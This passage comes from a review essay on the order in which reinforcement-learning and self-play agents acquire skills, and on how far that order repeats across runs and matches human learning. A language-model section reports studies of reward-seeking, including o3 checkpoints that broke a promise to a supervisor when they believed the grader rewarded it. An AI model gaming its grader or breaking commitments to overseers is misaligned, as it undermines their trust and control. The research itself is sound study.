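The two-choice model fits AlphaZero less well than some of the other systems in earlier sections, because AlphaZero's network learns to match the probabilities that its search produces, which is closer to supervised learning than to policy gradient. A good move with a prior of 1% can therefore gain probability quickly once the search gives it a high probability. But the search must find the move first, and a low prior makes that less likely. Any long wait before AlphaZero learns a good move should therefore come mostly from the search, which would be consistent with its late learning of ladders.

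The hide-and-seek agents and many of the crafting agents used PPO, a policy gradient method, so the two-choice model should suit them better. Even for these agents, starting chances don't fully predict the order of learning. A random Crafter agent collects saplings about twice as often as wood, yet PPO ended up collecting wood more often. Wood leads to more rewards later in the episode, which the two-choice model doesn't include.

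Self-play also breaks the assumption that the reward for a skill stays the same. For example, the time before seekers began using ramps included a period before there were forts, when the skill was hardly worth learning, and a period when it was valuable but rare. The theory behind λ also assumes a fixed environment in which no episode can turn out better than the best policy's average from the same start. A game against an opponent who sometimes blunders does not meet this condition.

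Several of these explanations can fit the same observation. AlphaZero may have learned material before king safety because material is simpler to compute, or because it better predicts who wins between weak players. The small models show that either cause could be enough, but distinguishing them would take an experiment that changes one while holding the other fixed.

### What changes first in language models

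Language models are a different test because they already have many behaviours when reinforcement learning begins, and training mostly changes how often each one occurs. If a trait appears in an answer with probability q and raises the average reward by d, then q rises at the rate d(q(1 − q))² in the two-choice model. A trait that appears in 20% of answers and earns an extra 0.1 would spread about 26 times as fast as one that appears in 1% and earns an extra 1. Common traits with a slight advantage should therefore change before rare traits with a large one.

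*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether a hidden trait can pass to a language model through a judge's scores. In one group of runs, a Llama model had to write syllables in a valid format. Its share of valid output started at about 53% and passed 90% between training steps 32 and 48. In runs where the trait transferred, the transfer measure reached half its final value between steps 32 and 64. The paper concludes that format comes first, but the two periods overlap, and 90% is a different kind of threshold from half the final value. Several other groups of runs produced almost entirely valid output, so they provide less evidence about which came first.

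Individual tasks may also show the plateau and sudden rise of the two-choice model. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said that success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, while the average over dozens of tasks improves smoothly. He was describing experience rather than a published experiment, in the podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), as reported by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远*. In the two-choice model, an agent that climbs from 0.5% to 90% spends 88% of that time below 10%. If tasks start at many different levels, they jump at different times, so the average rises gradually.

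The most detailed measurements are of reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader when the users and grader want the same thing. The researchers therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred one way of writing a loop and users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. The checkpoint counted as siding with the grader if each copy used the style its grader supposedly preferred more often than the other copy did.

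This tendency, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during training, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
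|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader than the early one. This is evidence that reward-seeking grew over the run, but not that it appeared after some other skill, since the early checkpoint already showed a little of it. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Later checkpoints may also absorb or apply the invented documents differently, but the results for the other parties were fairly stable, so this is less likely to explain the whole effect.

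*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the effect. The two models differ in their training, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several models and training systems. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. A trick for one type of puzzle isn't reinforced by the other tasks, but working out what the grader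 wants can help in many of them, which might be why it spreads in some runs.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking that is very rare at first can become dominant if training is varied enough, and the rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes. A general habit can therefore overtake specialised ones that started out more common. The two-choice model would not show this because it treats every skill separately. Geodesic, a research group, has used another toy model to study how the starting point affects later learning, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics like those in ray interference.

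Feedback of this kind could greatly amplify small accidents when the model also supplies its own reward. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 runs in which a small language model scored its own answers. All the runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but some ended with a model that claimed human-like feelings, and others with one that wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense or praised its own answer. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a model that grades itself is an extreme case, since most agents in earlier sections got their rewards from the rules of a game.

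## How far the order repeats from run to run

Three of the reported orders each come from a single training run, so nobody knows whether they would repeat. These are the orders in which AlphaGo Zero took up corner sequences, AlphaStar moved away from early rushes, and the capture-the-flag agents changed their tactics. Researchers did several runs each for chess, hide-and-seek and the crafting games, but they often compared something other than the order across runs.

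| Case | Independent runs | What the runs compare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, concepts that probes can read | 2 | Skills and timing | Same concepts at about the same steps |
| Chess, weights in the evaluation | 3 | Order | Material before king safety, threats and mobility |
| Chess, reply to the Ruy Lopez | 4 | Final preference | Two runs chose each reply |
| Go, corner sequences | 1 | Nothing | Unknown |
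| Go, ladder errors in ELF OpenGo | 1 | Nothing | Unknown |
| Hex | 4, with different networks | Where the network holds concepts | Similar |
| Hide-and-seek, original game | 3 | Order | Six phases, dated once for all three runs |
| Hide-and-seek, enlarged room | At least 8 per condition | Skills | 25% to 100% of runs reached ramp defence |
| Capture the flag | 1 population | Nothing | Unknown |
| Humanoid football with drills | 3 populations | Skills | Similar standard |
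| Humanoid football without drills | 3 populations | Skills | One learned to run, two rolled |
| StarCraft | 1 for each of two versions | Nothing | Unknown |
| Crafter | 10 per method | Average success rates | Forced order held, free order varied with the method |
| Minecraft, DreamerV3 | 10 | Skills | All found a diamond |
| Mouse and cheese | 14 or 15 in each of 12 settings | Order and timing | Some runs skipped a phase |

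Even with many runs, published averages can't show whether the order repeats from run to run. Hafner's success rates for Crafter, for example, can't show whether one agent learned to place plants before tables while another learned to place tables first.

### Measuring agreement between two orders

McGrath and colleagues compared their two sets of chess plots by eye. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), would put a number on the agreement. It takes every pair of skills and checks whether both runs learned them in the same order:

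τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Identical orders score 1 and opposite orders score −1. Suppose two Crafter agents learn four skills in these orders:

- Run 1: collect wood, place table, collect sapling, place plant
- Run 2: collect wood, collect sapling, place table, place plant

Four skills make six pairs. The runs disagree only about the table and the sapling, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

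The rules guarantee some of this apparently good agreement. Wood has to come before the table and the sapling before the plant, which leaves only six possible orders. If each run picked one of the six at random, τ would average 0.48 instead of 0. Even if one run finished the wood chain before starting the plant chain and the other did the opposite, τ would be −0.33 instead of −1. A value of τ therefore means little unless we know what the prerequisites alone would produce.

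The calculation also has to count skills as tied if they first appear at the same checkpoint, and it leaves out any skill that one of the runs never learned. If one hide-and-seek run stalls after fort building and another goes on to ramp defence, they still score 1 on the two phases they share.

### What three agreeing runs show

The two three-step chains in Crafter allow 20 orders. If all of them were equally likely, a second and a third run would both match the first by chance once in 20 × 20 = 400 times. Such agreement would be strong evidence that something other than chance favours the order. This doesn't apply to a forced order, since every run has to follow it.

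The first four phases of hide-and-seek could hardly have come in any other order, so the three original runs would probably have matched on these phases however much chance affected the rest of the agents' learning.

The chess result is more informative, because the rules of chess don't force an agent to learn material before king safety. If material, king safety, threats and mobility were equally likely to come first, the same concept would come first in all three runs one time in 16. Material probably came first in each run, given the error bars that McGrath and colleagues report, so this is fair evidence of a real tendency to learn it first.

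Three agreeing runs also can't show that an order is universal. If 70% of all runs followed one order, three runs would all follow it 34% of the time. Even with ten agreeing runs, we couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that a quarter of all runs break the order. But one clear exception shows that an order isn't fixed.

### How much seeds change the results

Most research on random seeds concerns scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two earlier studies. Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that several published improvements on Atari video games disappeared or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty.

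Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used far more runs. On each of 59 simulated control tasks, they trained 100 agents with PPO, the method behind the hide-and-seek agents, and 100 with another method, SAC. The distribution of scores was often skewed or had two peaks. On a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. A researcher who trained only three PPO agents on this task would see no failures about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

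Tanaka and Mahmood score each run by its average return over all of training. A run that learns the same skills in the same order as another, but more slowly, therefore gets a lower score, while two runs that learn in different orders can score the same. Their results show that speed and success vary a great deal, but not whether the order does.

They do show why averaging across runs is a poor way to date phases such as those in hide-and-seek. When some runs succeed and others fail, the average curve can differ from that of every individual run.

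How much runs vary also depends on the learning method. On 21 tasks, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs averaged 29% of the possible score range for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, a method that learns a model of its environment. Standardising the activity inside the network narrowed the gap for PPO but mostly left it unchanged for SAC. An order that varies between PPO runs might therefore be more stable with another method, even in the same game.

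In a small system, the random seed can determine the entire run. *GzDRL* (2026) introduces software for training simulated robots and tests it on a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed produced identical checkpoints. Five runs with different seeds produced no identical checkpoints, and their final scores had a standard deviation of 7% of the mean.

Runs that start from the same trained model can end with much closer scores. *MLToolBench* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning three times from one language model that had already learned from examples, and the success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1 percentage point. But similar scores don't guarantee similar behaviour. For three runs with the same training objective, *Why2Speak* (2026) reports values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a behavioural measure it uses to study whether a model's reasoning is faithful. This variation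 was larger than the difference between the two objectives the paper compared.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI repeated one of the largest self-play experiments, although not to test the order of learning. Its agents, OpenAI Five, learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a first run that lasted ten months. During the run, OpenAI changed the game version, the network and the available actions more than 20 times, adapting the existing network each time so that training could continue. The agents beat the world champions in April 2019.

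The researchers then trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final game and network. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

Rerun shows that the first run's strength was not luck and that reaching it didn't require the same long sequence of changes. Too much else differed between the runs for this to be a clean test of the seed. Early in the first run, the agents favoured large group fights over gathering resources, and they later learned to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes. The published comparison covers playing strength, not the order of learning, so we don't know whether Rerun went through the same change.

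Order did have an effect with one item, the Divine Rapier. It is a powerful weapon that a hero drops on dying, so the opponents can take it. It became available five months into the first run and caused no obvious trouble. In Rerun it was available from the start, and when the agents began to use it, they became weaker against a fixed set of opponents. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the item, the agents kept improving.

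Berner and colleagues suspect that the first agents avoided the problem because they encountered the item only after training had begun to reward them fully as a team, but they did not test this explanation separately. Still, the same item seems to have had different effects on agents with different histories, even though both runs eventually produced very strong players.

### Separating the seed from everything else

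To measure the effect of the seed, researchers have to keep the network, the amount of training and the other settings fixed, as they did for AlphaZero's replies to the Ruy Lopez. They need several seeds for each value of a setting to measure that setting's effect, because otherwise an unlucky run can look like an effect of the setting. When Berner and colleagues varied the number of heroes, for example, the run with five heroes did badly at first. They thought instability in that run was a more likely cause than the number of heroes.

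Changing the network often changes when strategies appear. Baker and colleagues compared two hide-and-seek networks with a similar number of parameters. One could relate the objects in the game to each other before combining the information, while the other only combined it. The first needed fewer episodes to reach ramp defence, although each episode took more computing.

Scale can also change the timing. In early Dota 2 training, an eightfold increase in batch size let agents reach a given rating about 2.5 times as fast. Reusing each piece of data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and with about six uses the agent seemed to plateau at a low skill level.

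A change that delays a skill can therefore prevent it from appearing if the delay is long enough or the training budget is too short. A run that lacks a late skill may be following the same order as the others but be further behind, or it may have settled on a different strategy. Training it for longer would help distinguish these cases, although a run that still lacks the skill after twice as much training could learn it later.

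Settings can also determine how much the seed matters. In the mouse-and-cheese task of Elliott and colleagues, some settings made every run skip a phase, while another made only some runs skip it. Chance may matter most at intermediate settings, where neither path is clearly favoured. Testing many seeds at a single setting could miss this.

### Which parts should repeat

An order tends to repeat from run to run when one skill is a prerequisite for another, and less strongly when one strategy is a counter to another. Without either relationship, the order should still repeat if one skill improves results much earlier in training than another. This may be why material comes first in AlphaZero's evaluation. When two choices are about equally good, as with the replies to the Ruy Lopez, chance differences between runs have more influence.

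The order should also vary more between runs when skills depend on lucky discoveries than when agents learn them gradually. Suppose an agent discovers two unrelated skills by chance, and its chance of discovering each one is small and stays constant from episode to episode. If one skill takes 100 million episodes on average and the other takes 200 million, the slower skill would still come first in a third of runs. If the agent instead learned both gradually, and the time each took varied by only about 10% between runs, the slower skill would almost never come first.

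Hide-and-seek agents seem to discover ramp use more by luck, while chess agents may learn many concepts more gradually, since millions of games provide evidence about them. This would help explain why AlphaZero's concepts appeared at similar times in two runs while many hide-and-seek runs stalled in the enlarged room. But the systems differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

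A better starting point can also reduce the role of chance. In humanoid football, for example, the drills meant the players did not have to discover how to run, which is difficult.

### Failed runs that go unreported

Published runs may be more consistent than the full set of runs researchers started, because a team may abandon a run that is going badly, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the settings until training works. OpenAI Five's 180 days of training were spread over ten months, partly because the researchers had to restart it and undo changes. Their published list of major changes leaves out those they reversed after training failed.

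This kind of selection can make both the skills and their order look more reliable than they are. Suppose a researcher trained hide-and-seek agents in the enlarged room with random starting places but reported only the runs that reached ramp defence. All the published runs would have learned the skill, although three-quarters of the original runs had not. Any runs that stalled after following an unusual order would also be missing. To avoid this, researchers could list every run they started, when it learned each skill, and which skills it never learned.

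## Whether agents repeat the human order of learning

Human beginners learn what the chess pieces are worth almost at once, and material is also the first concept that AlphaZero's evaluation reflects. In Go, teachers show ladders to beginners, but AlphaGo Zero learned them late. Whether agents repeat the human order depends partly on which human order we mean, because there are at least four.

### Four human orders

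| Human order | What it describes | Relevant cases |
|---|---|---|
| One beginner's progress | When a single player acquires each skill | Material in chess, first tactics in backgammon |
| Teaching | When teachers and books introduce each idea | Piece values in chess, ladders in Go |
| Recorded history | When experts took up each idea | Openings in chess, Go and backgammon |
| Child development | When children acquire general abilities | None directly |

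The order in which a person learns ideas can be very different from the order in which people discovered them. A chess beginner today can read about the Berlin defence in the first month, although experts needed more than 150 years to work out how good it was.

There is little evidence on how individual beginners learn. McGrath and colleagues say that material values are among the first things a beginner learns, which is surely right, but they did not track any beginners. A person may also know that a queen is worth nine pawns only because a teacher said so, in which case the knowledge reflects teaching rather than discovery through play.

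None of the studies covered so far tested agents and children on the same tasks. The closest case is the hide-and-seek agents, which became worse at counting hidden boxes after the first phase. Infants also learn to keep track of hidden objects, but they don't lose the ability as they grow up.

### TD-Gammon

The earliest detailed account of learning order in self-play concerns backgammon. Players roll dice and race their pieces, called checkers, along a track of numbered points. A player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the start. Two checkers on the same point are safe and block the opponent from landing there.

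Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that learned the game by playing both sides. It scored every position it could reach with the current roll and moved to the best one. After each move, training changed the network's parameters w by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where the sum runs over all positions k up to the current one, t. Yₜ is the network's estimate of the result at time t, α sets the size of the update, and ∇Yₖ is the change in parameters that raises the estimate for position k fastest. If the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move, training also raises the estimates for the positions that led there. With λ = 0.7, for example, the position two moves earlier gets 49% of the full correction. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

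In the first experiments, the networks received only the number of checkers on each point. Their first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games, they had learned to hit enemy checkers, avoid leaving their own checkers exposed, and occupy new points. They learned more sophisticated concepts after several tens of thousands of games. The best of these networks trained for 200,000 games and reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to an earlier program that had learned from expert games and used expert-designed inputs.

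Tesauro noticed that all the early concepts can be expressed by a weighted sum of the inputs, which gives each feature a fixed value regardless of the rest of the board. The later concepts depend on context. Holding the 7 point is useful early in the game as a block and a landing place, but becomes a liability once a player's other checkers have come home. If it were worth +0.10 in 80% of positions and −0.05 in the rest, a weighted sum would give it a value of about +0.07 everywhere, which is roughly right in most positions but badly wrong near the end of the game.

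Tesauro's network already played better than a typical human beginner when it used only a simple early strategy. Its early tactics resemble those a beginner might learn, but it applied them more effectively, so an agent and a person with similar concepts may play at quite different levels. Tesauro describes the order of learning in words, without learning curves, so we can't tell how sharply the early concepts were separated from the later ones.

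### Is there a natural order?

In their preprint, McGrath and colleagues ask whether chess knowledge develops in a natural order that comes from the game itself or in an order that is a matter of chance. In their journal article, they suggest "a natural sequence" in which AlphaZero discovers piece values, then quickly acquires basic opening knowledge, and then refines it.

TD-Gammon first learned a weighted sum of what was on the board, which makes it look less accidental that chess agents learn material before king safety. Material is also a weighted sum, while king safety depends on how the pieces stand in relation to each other. AlphaGo Zero's early attempts to capture stones fit the same pattern. In all three games, agents trained with different methods seem to begin with simple features that help predict the winner between weak players.

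The order in which agents learn may reflect how neural networks learn as much as the structure of the games. Tesauro points out that networks often first learn the part of a task that a weighted sum can capture, even in supervised learning. People may learn the value of chess pieces early because teachers mention it early, or because losing a queen is an obvious disaster. The human and machine orders could therefore agree for different reasons. Researchers could make a fairer comparison than textbooks or histories of expert play allow by teaching people only the rules of an unfamiliar game, letting them play each other without books or coaches, and testing them regularly.

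Ladders in Go are the clearest case against a single natural order, at least if the human order means the order in which people are taught. An agent reached a very high level at Go while still weak at ladders, which people can work out step by step. TD-Gammon also reached a very high level at backgammon with a similar weakness. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, judged that the program was far better than he was in vague positions but worse in some technical ones, where people can calculate the right play.

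The historical record is also evidence against a single order of learning, since AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed during training while human openings became more varied over time. Different AlphaZero training runs also favoured different replies to the Ruy Lopez, so there is no single AlphaZero order that human history could match in every detail.

In one respect, AlphaZero appears to have repeated the order found in chess history. Kramnik had the impression that it learned tactics before positional play, and human chess also moved from open attacks to slower manoeuvring. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) describes an 18th-century style that valued winning with flair. Players could consider it ungentlemanly to decline a gambit, an offer of material in return for an attack. By the 1927 world championship, the trend was long-term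 positional play. If good manners required players to accept gambits, the early preference for attacks doesn't show that positional play was harder to discover.

Humans and machines can also show similar patterns of play because of the game itself, even if they learn differently. In records of human chess and Go, the popularity of openings roughly follows Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/nᵅ. With α = 1, the tenth most common opening occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. A similar pattern can arise without imitation. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found it in the positions that AlphaZero agents reached in Connect Four and Pentago, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. Even random play produced it, because a game branches out from a single starting position.

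Neumann and Gros also found that agents evaluated common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common positions come early in the game and take a conventional program much longer to solve. This suggests that frequent practice can matter more than difficulty in determining what an agent learns first. However, they compared trained agents of different sizes rather than checkpoints from one run, so the order of learning over time is an inference. Human teachers can avoid this dependence on frequency by setting up a rare position and having students practise it many times.

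### How chess players copy each other

Players copy, teach and react to each other, so recorded history doesn't show them discovering ideas independently. Lappo and colleagues measured some of these effects in 3.45 million chess games played from 1971 to 2019 between players rated 2000 or higher. They start from a model in which players choose moves at random from the previous year's games, so a move played in 30% of games one year is expected to be played in 30% the next.

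They then give each move a fitness, f, that can make it spread or decline. Ignoring chance, a move with share pᵢ this year has a share next year of

fᵢpᵢ / Σ fⱼpⱼ

where the sum runs over all the moves. If a move has a 20% share and a fitness of 1.1, while every other move has a fitness of 1, its share grows to 21.6% after one year and about 39% after ten. In the full model, fitness can depend on how common the move already is, and further terms allow for its results among all players and for its results and popularity among the top 50.

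*Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* reports a different influence in each of three openings:

| Position | Games | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to 1. d4 | 1,083,146 | Players favoured moves that had become less common |
| White's third move in the Caro–Kann | 80,890 | A capture declined as players lost with it |
| White's sixth move in the Najdorf Sicilian | 82,557 | A pawn move spread after the top 50 did well with it |

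Anti-conformity, the preference for less common moves, shifted the probability of the reply 1...d5 by up to 1.9% from what random copying would give. The effect is small in a single year, but it could help explain why several openings stay in use. A rare move can surprise an opponent who has prepared for the usual ones. AlphaZero doesn't study particular opponents before a game, so it gains nothing from such surprise, and its training may instead amplify any small preference it already has.

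Anti-conformity can't yet explain why human openings widened over five centuries. The model covers only 1980 to 2019, and Lappo and colleagues suggest that chess engines may have helped cause anti-conformity by making it easy to prepare against popular lines. They also cite an earlier study of about 31,000 Go games, in which players tended to conform to a common first move. They think Go players had less reason to avoid popular moves because the opening offers more possibilities and strong programs arrived much later.

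The model also can't distinguish copying from study. A player who sees a grandmaster win with a new move may check it with an engine before playing it, which looks the same in the data as simple imitation. The pawn move 6. h3 in the Najdorf may be an example, since strong engines rate such moves highly and top players often have teams who study engine suggestions.

Fashion can influence players most in positions like this one, where several moves are about equally strong. Chance also seems to explain why AlphaZero runs differ in these positions. Human chess history is a single run, and if Kramnik had prepared a different defence in 2000, the Berlin might have stayed unfashionable for much longer.

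### What people bring to a game

People also start with knowledge that agents lack. Someone who has never played Go can see that a ladder runs diagonally across the board and can understand an explanation such as "it continues until it reaches the edge". The human experts in Crafter had instructions to read, but an agent that starts from random play has to learn even the goal of the game from its rewards.

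Agents can also practise far more than people. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000, slightly fewer than the best of Tesauro's first networks played. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, about 240 times as many as the person. It could learn an idea slowly from small differences in results, but a person who waited for such evidence would never become strong, so it is reasonable for people to trust teachers, simple rules and the examples of strong players.

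People and agents may also learn to favor different positions. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) reports that strong engines keep positions complicated for longer than the best grandmasters do. Human players often simplify, which reduces the risk of a mistake and can save effort. Among people, total tension rises with rating. The study compares players of different strengths rather than following anyone's progress, and the engines had far more computing power for looking ahead, so the results don't show when an agent learns to handle complicated positions. They do suggest that learning when to simplify matters more for a person than for AlphaZero.

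In chess, as in Go, recent human play is a poor comparison because players learn from engines. In a survey described in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced the variety of playing styles, though this is their opinion and not a measurement of games.

### Finding what AlphaZero learned late

If AlphaZero's order of learning extends beyond the human one, its later training should contain ideas that people have not yet found. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas by comparing two versions of AlphaZero from its training history. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The researchers searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the two networks preferred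 different moves, because these differences reflect changes made late in training.

For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line that the search had also considered. They looked for a direction v in the network's activity that was stronger along the better line:

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activity after t moves of the better and worse lines, respectively. As with the probes, keeping the sum small keeps the concept simple. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The method can find only concepts that correspond to a single direction.

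Many of these directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first checked whether an earlier checkpoint could learn each concept. The student was the latest checkpoint that agreed with the teacher's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to match the teacher on some of the positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

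For the plotted concepts, the student was a version of AlphaZero from 16,000 training steps, when Kramnik found its understanding of material crude. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student performed on new positions at a level that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps to reach. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

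This is some of the best evidence that the order of learning in self-play isn't fixed by what the network is able to learn. A student checkpoint could learn at least part of a late concept early from well-chosen examples. However, the test measured only whether the student picked the teacher's move in selected positions, so the student may not have been able to use the concept in a whole game. The filter was also designed to keep the concepts that were easiest to teach.

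To test for novelty, the last filter compared the network's activity on human games and on AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the activity on AlphaZero's games, which removed a further 27.1%. In the last layer of the network's main body, this activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The difference is only 5%, and the network had trained on AlphaZero's games, so it may just represent them in more detail. The filter is a reasonable way to find candidates, but passing it doesn't prove that a concept is unknown to people.

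### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
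|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts they studied between them, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, and that variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fair evidence of improvement but much weaker than the published standard error implies.

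The study also had no comparison group. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, but there were so few that the second set could have been easier. The players may also have learned from the first set to look for strange moves in general, rather than to recognise particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. A comparison group of grandmasters could study equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the test puzzles, much as some of the student networks trained on random positions.

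### Concepts missing from the human sequence

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, the weakness let AlphaZero give up its queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. It did this for a long-term advantage rather than an immediate attack.

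Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material, but the combination seemed new, and one grandmaster described part of a related plan as "not natural". The player's score on this concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. The missing knowledge was therefore more like an unfamiliar way of combining several known ideas than an undiscovered piece value.

Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn strong assumptions about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Both may learn the value of material first, but AlphaZero seems to have become more willing to put other considerations ahead of it. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can learn to do the same in at least some positions.

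In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in another strong chess network. Early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may compute things people have no name for, although, as with AlphaZero, a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the network no longer represents a concept.

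People may not adopt some machine ideas because they can't carry them out. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine recommendations often depend on a long series of precise moves that most players could not find. Such recommendations are of little use to these players if one natural-looking mistake can erase the advantage.

In backgammon, analysis with TD-Gammon favored an idea that people could use but had rejected. For about 30 years, nearly all experts played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong position if the opponent misses it. In 1992, an article by the former world champion Bill Robertie included an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives many times and got better results by splitting the two rearmost checkers. A few top players tried splitting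 and won tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost vanished from tournaments. This version of TD-Gammon used some expert-designed inputs, so it had not learned entirely by itself. But splitting requires no long calculation, and experts had probably neglected it because almost everyone they learned from preferred to slot.
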